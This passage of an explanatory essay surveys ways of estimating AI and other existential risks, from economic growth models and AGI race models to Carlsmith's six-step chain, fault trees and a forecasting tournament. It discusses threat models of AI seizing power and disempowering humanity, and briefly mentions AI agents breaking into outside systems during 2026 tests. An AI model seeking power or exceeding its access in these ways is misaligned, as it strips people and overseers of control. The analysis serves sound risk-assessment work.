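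Nordhaus studied economic disasters in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. His estimates for declines of at least 15% imply that disasters become about 19 times rarer with each further halving of output. If η is 2, each halving makes an extra unit of consumption only four times as valuable, so the sum is finite. Nordhaus concluded that the tail isn't fat enough for the theorem to apply at normal levels of risk aversion.

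That conclusion is less secure for the worst disasters. Among declines of more than 70%, each further halving makes a disaster only about five times rarer. If η is 3, each halving also makes the extra unit eight times as valuable, so the sum is infinite again. Nordhaus had few such cases, and the most extreme were all from Liberia. Countries in trouble can also get food, loans and refuge from the rest of the world, which wouldn't be possible in a global catastrophe.

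The theorem matters less for human extinction than its name suggests. No loss of life could be larger, so there is no endless series of worse outcomes to add up. The expected loss is the probability of extinction multiplied by the value people put on avoiding it, and the theorem doesn't supply either number.

### Takeovers and races

Jones's model includes only one way for AI to cause extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) describes several ways. It considers AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people and takes over the world's most important decisions. If the AI's goals conflict with human welfare, humanity might die out immediately. People might also survive the takeover and die out later, either through a random event after the danger has built up unnoticed, or because the AI learns something new or gains a capability that leads it to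 act.

These possibilities have different hazard functions. Immediate extinction is a spike in the hazard at the takeover, while the random event is a continuing hazard. If extinction follows a new capability, the spike comes later, at a date nobody knows in advance. Surviving the first year after a takeover would rule out immediate extinction but give little reassurance about the other two possibilities.

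Growiec and Prettner compare these outcomes with one they call "cornucopia", in which the AI shares human goals and the economy grows about as fast as computing power, which has historically grown 20% to 30% a year. They find that a planner acting for all of humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction. If the risk can't be eliminated, the planner may prefer not to develop such AI.

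Their main exception is when there is no limit to how much welfare consumption can provide. If welfare is 1 − 1/c, where c is consumption, as in the earlier example of risky research, someone with a consumption of 20 has a welfare of 0.95. No amount of growth could raise it above 1, so they should never accept more than a 5% risk of extinction in return for growth. But if welfare is the logarithm of c, it has no upper limit. Raising consumption from 20 to 400 would double their welfare, so they should accept a risk of up to 50% for that increase. At 25% growth a year, consumption would take between 13 and 14 years to reach 400.

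Two planners can thus agree on the probability of extinction and the rate of growth but disagree about whether to build the AI. Nobody has observed how people value consumption 20 times higher than today's. Even if welfare has no upper limit, Growiec and Prettner's planner would pay a lot to make the AI safer.

In practice, competing companies and governments make the decisions about AI. In a discussion of an early model by Aschenbrenner, one commenter objected that a planner acting for the whole world would never have built nuclear weapons. Countries built them because they feared each other, and a model with a single planner leaves this out.

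*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Each company divides its limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of developing AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe.

A company can have a reason to race even if it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Suppose being first is worth $10 billion to a company if all goes well, but there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that would cost every company the equivalent of $100 billion. The expected value of winning is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100, or a loss of $12 billion. But if a rival wins, the company faces the same risk of catastrophe without the prize, for an expected loss of $20 billion. Each company would therefore rather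 win than let a rival win, even though they would all be better off if nobody built AGI.

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, companies behave this way once the market is larger than a critical size. In smaller markets, they expect to gain from achieving AGI. Dividing the industry's fixed resources among more companies makes them spend more on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Giving each company more resources also always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes a catastrophe more or less likely depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

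Mergers, limits on resources, ways for companies to make binding commitments, and a cautious public developer can all make AI safer in some versions of the model. The probability of catastrophe is partly an output of the model, because it depends on how much safety the companies choose, but the modellers still have to assume how much risk each unit of safety removes. The model can therefore help predict whether a merger would make AI safer, but it can't give the probability of catastrophe without further evidence.

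### What interest rates can reveal

Economists can look at what people do with their money instead of asking experts about the risk. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish have used real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates as evidence of whether investors expect AI to transform the world soon. This is an outside view because it doesn't require analyzing how AI might cause extinction.

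People who think the world may end in ten years have less reason to save for retirement and more reason to borrow and spend. If enough of them do so, interest rates rise. A trader who expects extinction can profit from this belief by borrowing money and spending it beforehand, without having to collect any winnings afterwards.

Rapid growth has a similar effect, because people who expect to be much richer see less need to save. Uncertainty about future consumption works in the opposite direction, since people save more when they might become poor. Weitzman gives the standard formula for a risk-free interest rate, which adds uncertainty to Ramsey's:

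r = δ + ηg − ½η²s².

Here s measures uncertainty about consumption growth. The formula has no separate term for extinction, but a constant yearly hazard raises δ by the same amount. The table uses η = 2.

| Situation | δ | Growth g | Uncertainty s | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | 1% | 1.5% | 2% | 3.9% |
| Extinction hazard of 1% a year | 2% | 1.5% | 2% | 4.9% |
| Slightly faster growth | 1% | 2% | 2% | 4.9% |
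| The same hazard and more uncertainty | 2% | 1.5% | 7.3% | 3.9% |

An economist who saw only an interest rate of 4.9% couldn't tell whether people expected extinction or slightly faster growth. A rate of 3.9% could occur in ordinary times, or when people feared extinction but were also saving in case they became poorer. Government borrowing, central banks' bond purchases and the savings of ageing populations also move interest rates.

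Interest rates are even less informative about one-off risks. If people expect a 10% chance of extinction within the next 30 years, the yearly interest rate on a 30-year bond rises by only about 0.35 percentage points. A 1% chance adds about 0.03 points, which would be impossible to distinguish from ordinary market movements. Yet in Jones's baseline, a 1% risk justifies spending 15.8% of GDP on safety.

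Low long-term interest rates are some evidence that investors as a whole don't expect either near-certain extinction or explosive growth within the next few decades. But they don't show whether the risk of extinction is 1% or 0.1%. They also reflect only what investors believe, and investors have no more experience of extinction than anyone else. Low rates may mainly reflect that most investors have never thought about the question.

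### How much the shape of the hazard matters

The early model by Aschenbrenner set the hazard rate with an equation of the form

λ = λ₀C^a/H^b,

where C is the total production of consumer goods and H is the total production of safety. The exponents a and b measure how strongly each affects the risk. If a is much larger than b, catastrophe is certain in the long run, even with a perfect planner. If it isn't, and people's desire for more consumption fades quickly enough as they get richer, the hazard can rise and then fall, and humanity has a chance of surviving.

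Critics objected that the exponents might change. Suppose a is 2 and b is 1. Each time production of consumer goods and production of safety both grow tenfold, the hazard also grows tenfold, because 10² divided by 10 is 10. If better safety technology eventually raises b to 3, each further tenfold increase cuts the hazard to a tenth of its previous level. Someone who measured both exponents today and assumed they were fixed would wrongly conclude that catastrophe was inevitable.

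People could also switch from dangerous products to safer ones, which would lower a. The order in which inventions arrive and the institutions that control them also matter, and two exponents can't capture all of this. The result also depends on the assumption about population growth. The population keeps growing in Aschenbrenner's model, but Trammell provisionally found that in a variant with a fixed population, catastrophe was no longer certain when a was much larger than b, as long as people's desire for more consumption faded quickly enough.

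The critics considered some of the model's conclusions more robust, including that people should be willing to give up more consumption for safety as they get richer. A period of high risk followed by a safer one can also arise from a few simple assumptions, without a detailed story about future inventions. This shows that a time of perils is possible, but the critics thought the model was weak evidence that humanity is in one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later version also uses fixed exponents.

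Model estimates are more sensitive to the shape of the hazard over longer periods, which is why Sepulveda-Jimenez's estimates for a thousand years ranged from about 1% to about 49%. Adding experts' extinction forecasts didn't solve the problem, because the data barely changed the starting value of the parameter linking those forecasts to the collapse in the models.

Jones's results are much less sensitive because they count only people alive today. Suppose a risk of 0.1% a year continues after the first decade for the 30 years that an average person then has left. This reduces their expected remaining life by about 1.5%. Avoiding the first 1% risk is then worth about $98,500 per person instead of $100,000.

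Whether the danger ends matters far more to someone who values all future generations equally than to a government that counts only its living citizens. For the former, removing a 1% risk this century is worth about 100 times as much if 10,000 safe centuries follow as if the same risk recurs every century. The government can set a safety budget without knowing whether the danger will ever end, but it still needs to know whether the risk its citizens face is closer to 1% or 0.1%.

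## Whether step-by-step analysis and forecasters do better

A government can't use an economic model to find out whether its citizens face a 1% or a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. It can ask an analyst to work out how the catastrophe would happen and how likely each stage is, or ask forecasters who have often been right about other things. Both methods have a track record, though mostly on events much smaller than extinction.

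### Breaking an event into steps

An event that has never happened may still be a combination of events that have. Engineers use this idea in fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to its causes. If several causes must occur together (an "and" gate), the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one cause is enough (an "or" gate), the analyst can approximate the combined probability by adding the individual ones, as long as they are small.

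Suppose a hospital has two backup generators, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing to start in a power cut. The hospital is left without power only if both fail. If the failures are independent, the risk is 1 in 10,000 per power cut, and analysts can calculate this without waiting for both generators to fail.

A chain of conditional probabilities suits events that come one after another. The analyst estimates the chance of the first step, then the chance of the second *given* the first, and so on, and multiplies the estimates. The steps don't have to be independent, because the analyst estimates the chance of each one assuming that the earlier ones have happened.

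Multiplying the probabilities of each step is easy, but estimating them may be hard. Scientists have estimated the risk that research on more transmissible flu viruses starts a pandemic from the chance that somebody in the laboratory catches the virus and the chance that the infection then gets out. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, found that two published estimates using these same two steps differed by a factor of more than ten million.

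### Six steps to losing control of AI

The best-known chain in the study of existential risk comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). Carlsmith asked how likely humanity was to permanently lose control to AI systems by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion, and that can also make plans and understand what power would let them do.

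| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of them seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
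| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called the 5% estimate "highly-unstable". It moved between 1% and 10% depending on Carlsmith's mood and which considerations came to mind. Using pessimistic or optimistic inputs for every step gave results from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% but did not publish new figures for the separate steps.

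The original numbers are now mainly of historical interest, but the chain is easy to update. Someone who thinks AI progress has made the first two steps certain can set both to 100%, which gives 9.9% for the whole chain. That person should also reconsider the later figures. If powerful systems arrive decades before 2070, researchers will have had less time to learn how to make them safe, which is a reason to raise the third figure.

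A chain also lets critics say exactly where they disagree. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) focuses on the third and fourth steps. People usually defend these by arguing that power is useful for almost any goal, so an AI with almost any goal would want it. Thorstad replies that money is also useful for most people's goals, yet few of them would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. The chain holds only if an AI wants power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it.

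Thorstad grants that training can produce the wrong goals. One team trained an agent to open chests with keys, and when keys were later plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. But that was a very simple system. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everybody tumours in order to find a cure for cancer sooner, the model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

The chatbot's answer is weak evidence about what an agent will do during a task. The AI agents that broke into outside systems during tests in 2026 could probably have explained why breaking in was wrong. But those incidents were far less serious than an attempt to take control of humanity, so they don't settle Thorstad's question of scale.

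### Linked steps and missing routes

The hospital's engineer may have made two mistakes. Suppose both generators draw on one fuel tank, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the fuel is contaminated and stops them both. The risk rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900. If the switch connecting the generators to the building also fails once in 500 power cuts, the risk rises to about 1 in 320. That is about 30 times the engineer's estimate for the hospital, even though the estimate for each generator was correct.

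Something similar happened at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in 1975. Workers checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to some insulation. The fire spread along the cables and disabled several safety systems that were supposed to back each other up.

Treating linked steps as independent can make a catastrophe look much less likely than it is. Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, and a forecaster gives each of them a 50% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance of all six is 1.6%. But suppose the forecaster actually thinks the problem is equally likely to be hard, which gives every step a 90% chance, or easy, which gives every step a 10% chance. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all six is 27%.

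Conditional probabilities should prevent this mistake, but Carlsmith warns that people find it hard to imagine having learned that the earlier steps came true. A person who considers the whole story far-fetched may judge the fifth step as things look today, instead of imagining a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. People are also reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so an analyst can lower the final estimate just by adding steps, as when ten steps at 90% each multiply to 35%.

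In 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, to give probabilities for Carlsmith's six steps. Their combined answers were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to 0.2%. Their combined answer for the whole chain was 1%, about five times as high. Part of the gap may come from how the answers were combined, since Beard and colleagues note that a group's median answers to separate questions needn't multiply to its median answer for the whole.

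Forgetting the switch, the other mistake at the hospital, corresponds to leaving out other routes to the same catastrophe. A chain covers only one route, so its product is a lower bound on the total risk. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for the others. Researchers who later rebuilt the chain as a computer model pointed out that its fourth step, which requires a trillion-dollar disaster, might not occur if an AI gained power lawfully as people handed over one responsibility after another.

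Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the whole chain was the wrong way round. In his view, catastrophe happens by default, and humanity needs many things to go right to avoid it. He put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 77% or more. The framing can matter as much as the numbers. If catastrophe requires six failures with a 90% chance each, it has a 53% chance of happening. If survival instead requires six successes with a 90% chance each, catastrophe still has a 47% chance, even though each failure has only a 10% chance.

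### Adding uncertainty and timing

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* replaced the single figure for each step with a range. It surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk about a version of Carlsmith's chain that assumed somebody would invent human-level AI. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from an AI out of human control. Modelling the spread of answers to each step gave a headline figure of 1.6%, and the risk was more likely than not to be below 3%.

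A two-step chain shows how the average risk can be far higher than most of the possible values. Suppose both steps must happen, each is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance, and the two chances are unrelated. The overall risk is then equally likely to be 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. It is below 10% in three cases out of four, because one low chance is enough to make the product low. But the average is 25%, which an analyst would also get by multiplying the average chances of the two steps, 50% by 50%.

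The spread therefore doesn't reduce the probability to use in a decision. When people's estimates of the steps are unrelated, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, which was 18.7% in the survey. If people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the others, the average of the products is higher. That may be why the respondents' direct estimates of the whole risk averaged 23.2%.

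The range does help with deciding what to study. If most of the danger comes from a minority of very dangerous worlds, finding out whether we live in one is very valuable. The essay recommends moving research money from the question of when AI will arrive to questions such as whether it will be easy to make safe.

A later essay by the same author added timing. Carlsmith's chain covers whether each step will happen, but the order of events also matters, because the catastrophe never happens if researchers find a lasting way to control AI before the last step. The author ran thousands of simulations in which the AI catastrophe, the lasting solution or an unrelated disaster could come first, and the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. The model assumes that the solution arrives all at once and removes the danger completely, which the author concedes is probably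 unrealistic.

A model of a one-off event still needs a hazard rate when the outcome depends on whether catastrophe or a lasting solution comes first. Suppose catastrophe has a constant hazard of 1% a year and a lasting solution arrives at a rate of 4% a year. The chance that catastrophe comes first is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Doubling the speed of safety research lowers that chance to about 11%, and halving the speed raises it to 33%.

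### When the argument itself is wrong

Carlsmith's 5% is a moderate probability. Extremely low ones have a different weakness, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain with a short formula. An analysis gives the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

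P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a safety report gives the risk of an experiment as one in a billion. There is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then contributes one in a million to the total risk, while the report's own estimate adds only about one in a billion. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and it would be practically the same if the report had given the risk as one in a trillion.

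One in a thousand is not a harsh estimate of how often scientists make serious mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite a study of medical journals which estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted.

The flaw can be in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin underestimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because he calculated it from the planet's heat before anyone knew about radioactivity. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Only nine years earlier, physicists had correctly calculated that the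 first nuclear test would not ignite the atmosphere.

Ord and colleagues used particle colliders as their main test case. Before one opened at Brookhaven in the United States, some people feared that it could create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. Its argument took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give it a 0.3% chance of containing a mistake. Five years after the collider started running, Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the safety case, which had ignored the fact that nobody could observe a universe where their own planet had been destroyed. After they corrected for this, the estimated risk was below one in a trillion, so that mistake had not hidden any danger.

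The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of odds below 1 in 10^40 that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No human reasoning is reliable enough to support such a number. Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept a risk equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths, and that the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion people then alive, the collider would be acceptable only if the chance of disaster given a flaw was below 0.15%.

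That last probability is the weak point of the method, and Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what it should be. If a safety argument is flawed, people are left with whatever estimate of the risk they would have had without it, which for most physics experiments might be far below one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues also answer the objection that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, by arguing that without a plausible mechanism for disaster, not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world.

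Analysts can reduce the problem by finding a second argument that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. The later safety analysis for the Geneva collider used three arguments. It argued that any microscopic black holes would evaporate, that if they didn't, they couldn't lose their electric charge, and that if they could both persist and lose their charge, natural collisions would long ago have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If three arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. But the arguments may rely on the same theory, and an error in it could make them fail together.

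The correction barely changes moderate estimates. If Carlsmith's argument has a 10% chance of being unsound, and the risk would then be 1%, the estimate falls from 5% to 4.6%. The correction matters for claims that a catastrophe is nearly impossible, and equally for claims that it is nearly certain.

### Shuttles and reactors

Nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk against a long record of outcomes, but engineers have used the same methods on machines that sometimes fail.

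The Space Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and two of those flights ended in the loss of the vehicle and crew, or about one in 68. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the first loss, of *Challenger* in 1986, found that NASA's managers put the risk at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at around 1 in 100. The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights was about one in a million on the managers' figure and 39% on the engineers'.

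Feynman also took an outside view, using the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 was a fair figure for mature rockets, and special care might bring it below 1 in 100. This crude estimate came about as close to the shuttle's eventual failure rate as the engineers' judgement did.

NASA later commissioned proper fault-tree studies. One from 1995 put the risk at about 1 in 145 per flight, which is consistent with one loss in the 110 flights after *Challenger*. A retrospective NASA study in 2011 put the risk at about 1 in 10 on the early flights and about 1 in 90 on the last ones. If the early figure is right, NASA had only about an 8% chance of completing the 24 flights before *Challenger* without a loss. The managers' confidence had probably grown with each success while the danger stayed roughly the same.

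*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the engineers who warned against launching *Challenger*, like people who warn about AI, had no large trials to rely on, and concludes that the two groups differ only in degree. But the degree matters, because the engineers had damaged seals from earlier flights to examine.

Nuclear power provides a longer record. In 1975, a study for the US government led by Norman Rasmussen used fault trees to estimate that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. American power reactors have since run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years, with one partial meltdown, at Three Mile Island in 1979. On Rasmussen's figure, the chance of at least one meltdown in that time was about 22%, so the American record is consistent with his estimate.

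The world record looks worse. In roughly 20,000 reactor-years, three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, have melted the cores of five reactors (not counting partial fuel damage at several early plants). At Rasmussen's rate, we would expect one melted core. If each meltdown were independent, the chance of five or more would be about 0.4%. But three of the five happened at Fukushima, where a single tsunami knocked out the power. The chance of three or more separate accidents is about 8%, which is low but not implausible, especially since Rasmussen studied American designs and Chernobyl's was very different.

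A review panel concluded in 1978 that it couldn't tell whether Rasmussen's probabilities were too high or too low, but that his margins of error were much too narrow. That still seems fair. Fault trees for shuttles and reactors have come within a factor of ten or so of what happened, while the NASA managers, who had no such analysis behind their number, were wrong by a factor of about 1,500. But the engineers could test valves and pumps one at a time and count their failures, which nobody can do with most of the steps in Carlsmith's chain.

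### A tournament about the end of the world

When people can't count failures, they usually ask experts. Beard and colleagues found that 45% of the sources they reviewed relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, including every source on AI. They recommended more structured ways of asking, in which experts must explain their answers and reconsider them after hearing other people's.

The largest attempt so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. It brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. Clancy (2024) describes its stages in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them, superforecasters with superforecasters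 and specialists with specialists. They then debated in mixed groups and finally saw other groups' arguments. They could revise their forecasts after each stage. The organizers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve in 2024 or 2030 and, on some questions, for predicting other participants' answers. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

The superforecasters' median forecast for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38%, while the AI experts' was 3%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion didn't materially change either side's views. If the two sides had disagreed mainly because each knew facts that the other didn't, the discussion should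 have narrowed the gap.

The forecasts are also relevant to the dispute between a constant rate and a one-off event, because the organizers asked about several dates. The table converts the median forecasts into an average yearly hazard rate for each period. The conversion is rough, since the median for each date may come from a different person.

| Event and forecasters | 2022–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
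|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people: superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| AI kills over 10% of people: AI experts | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1%: superforecasters | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1%: specialists | 0.15% | 0.36% | 0.05% |

Neither group expected a constant rate. In every row the hazard rises after 2030 and then falls, though only slightly for the superforecasters. The specialists expected the annual hazard from engineered pathogens to be about seven times as high before 2050 as afterward, which looks like a time of perils. None of these hazards falls close to zero by 2100, so the forecasts give little reason to expect the lasting safety that would make preventing extinction astronomically valuable.

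### Scoring the forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical individual was no more accurate than a simple rule of assuming that nothing will change, or one of assuming that the current trend will continue. The group's median forecast was more accurate than those of its individual members and probably more accurate than the no-change rule, but not more accurate than the trend rule.

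Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. On four measures, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and specialists 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and specialists 8.6%. For the scores AI systems reached on the other three measures, which were tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters had given probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, and specialists 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists.

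The AI experts underestimated AI by less, but their better record on mathematics benchmarks is only weak evidence that they are right about extinction. Faster progress in AI mostly supports the early steps of Carlsmith's chain, while the dispute is about later ones, such as whether an AI that has done great damage would go on to disempower everyone. The superforecasters who reviewed that chain in 2023 gave its first step 80%, more than Carlsmith's 65%. Their total was much lower because they gave the fourth step 25% and the fifth 5%, where Carlsmith had given 65% and 40%.

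The tournament's results support this caution. The institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-run questions and their estimates of any long-run risk. The most accurate quarter of forecasters were about as worried as the rest. Forecasting skill may still help with long-run questions, since 38 questions are a small sample and many of them were about things that hardly changed. But the results rule out the simplest way to settle the disagreement, which is to trust whichever side had the better short-run scores.

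Feedback on longer forecasts comes slowly. *Long range subjective probability* used forecasts that specialists made in 1988 and 1997 about changes to national borders and which countries would have nuclear weapons. Researchers chose these subjects, which change slowly and for familiar reasons, to give the forecasters a fair chance. The researchers still had to wait until 2022 to score all the forecasts.

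Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, add that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Forecasts of extinction can be scored only while it hasn't happened, so a forecaster who always gives it a probability of zero will have a perfect record until it does. Measuring skill on very unlikely events also requires a huge number of forecasts.

The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1%, and the specialists put it at 9%.

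### Choosing a method

Beard and colleagues rated the available methods on how well they use the evidence, how well they handle uncertainty, how easily a small research group could apply them, and how useful their results are for policy. The ratings are informal judgements that Beard and colleagues did not test against outcomes.

| Method | Use of evidence | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
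|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation and simple chains | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High to medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Averaged expert surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Surveys weighted by past accuracy | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |
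| Structured discussion among experts | High to medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

No method does well on everything, and the better ones take more work. Large scientific models score highest, but they exist only for dangers such as asteroids, climate change and pandemics. Prediction markets score poorly, partly because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. One proposal is to have people buy and sell places in survival shelters instead.

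A Bayesian network is a fault tree that can represent links between its parts. For the hospital, it would include the shared fuel tank and give each generator's chance of failing with clean fuel and with contaminated fuel. This corrects the mistake of treating linked steps as independent, but Beard and colleagues knew of no one who had used a Bayesian network to study existential risk directly. The network also needs a probability for every link, and for an unprecedented event those probabilities again come from expert judgement. The two methods therefore work better together, with the network used to organize the questions that experts answer.

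Weighting experts' forecasts by past accuracy is considered no better than averaging them equally, because nobody knows which past questions resemble extinction. The tournament has since given a concrete reason to agree with this view.

Asking experts for reasons may be more useful than asking them for better numbers. The risk researcher David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease how likely it was that a natural disease would kill a billion people. Many of them at first said this was impossible. He then asked for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and had them describe what such a disease would have to be like. Afterwards only one still thought it impossible, arguing that public health services would always respond well enough to stop it. Other people can test that argument against past epidemics, but they could not test a bare probability of zero that way.
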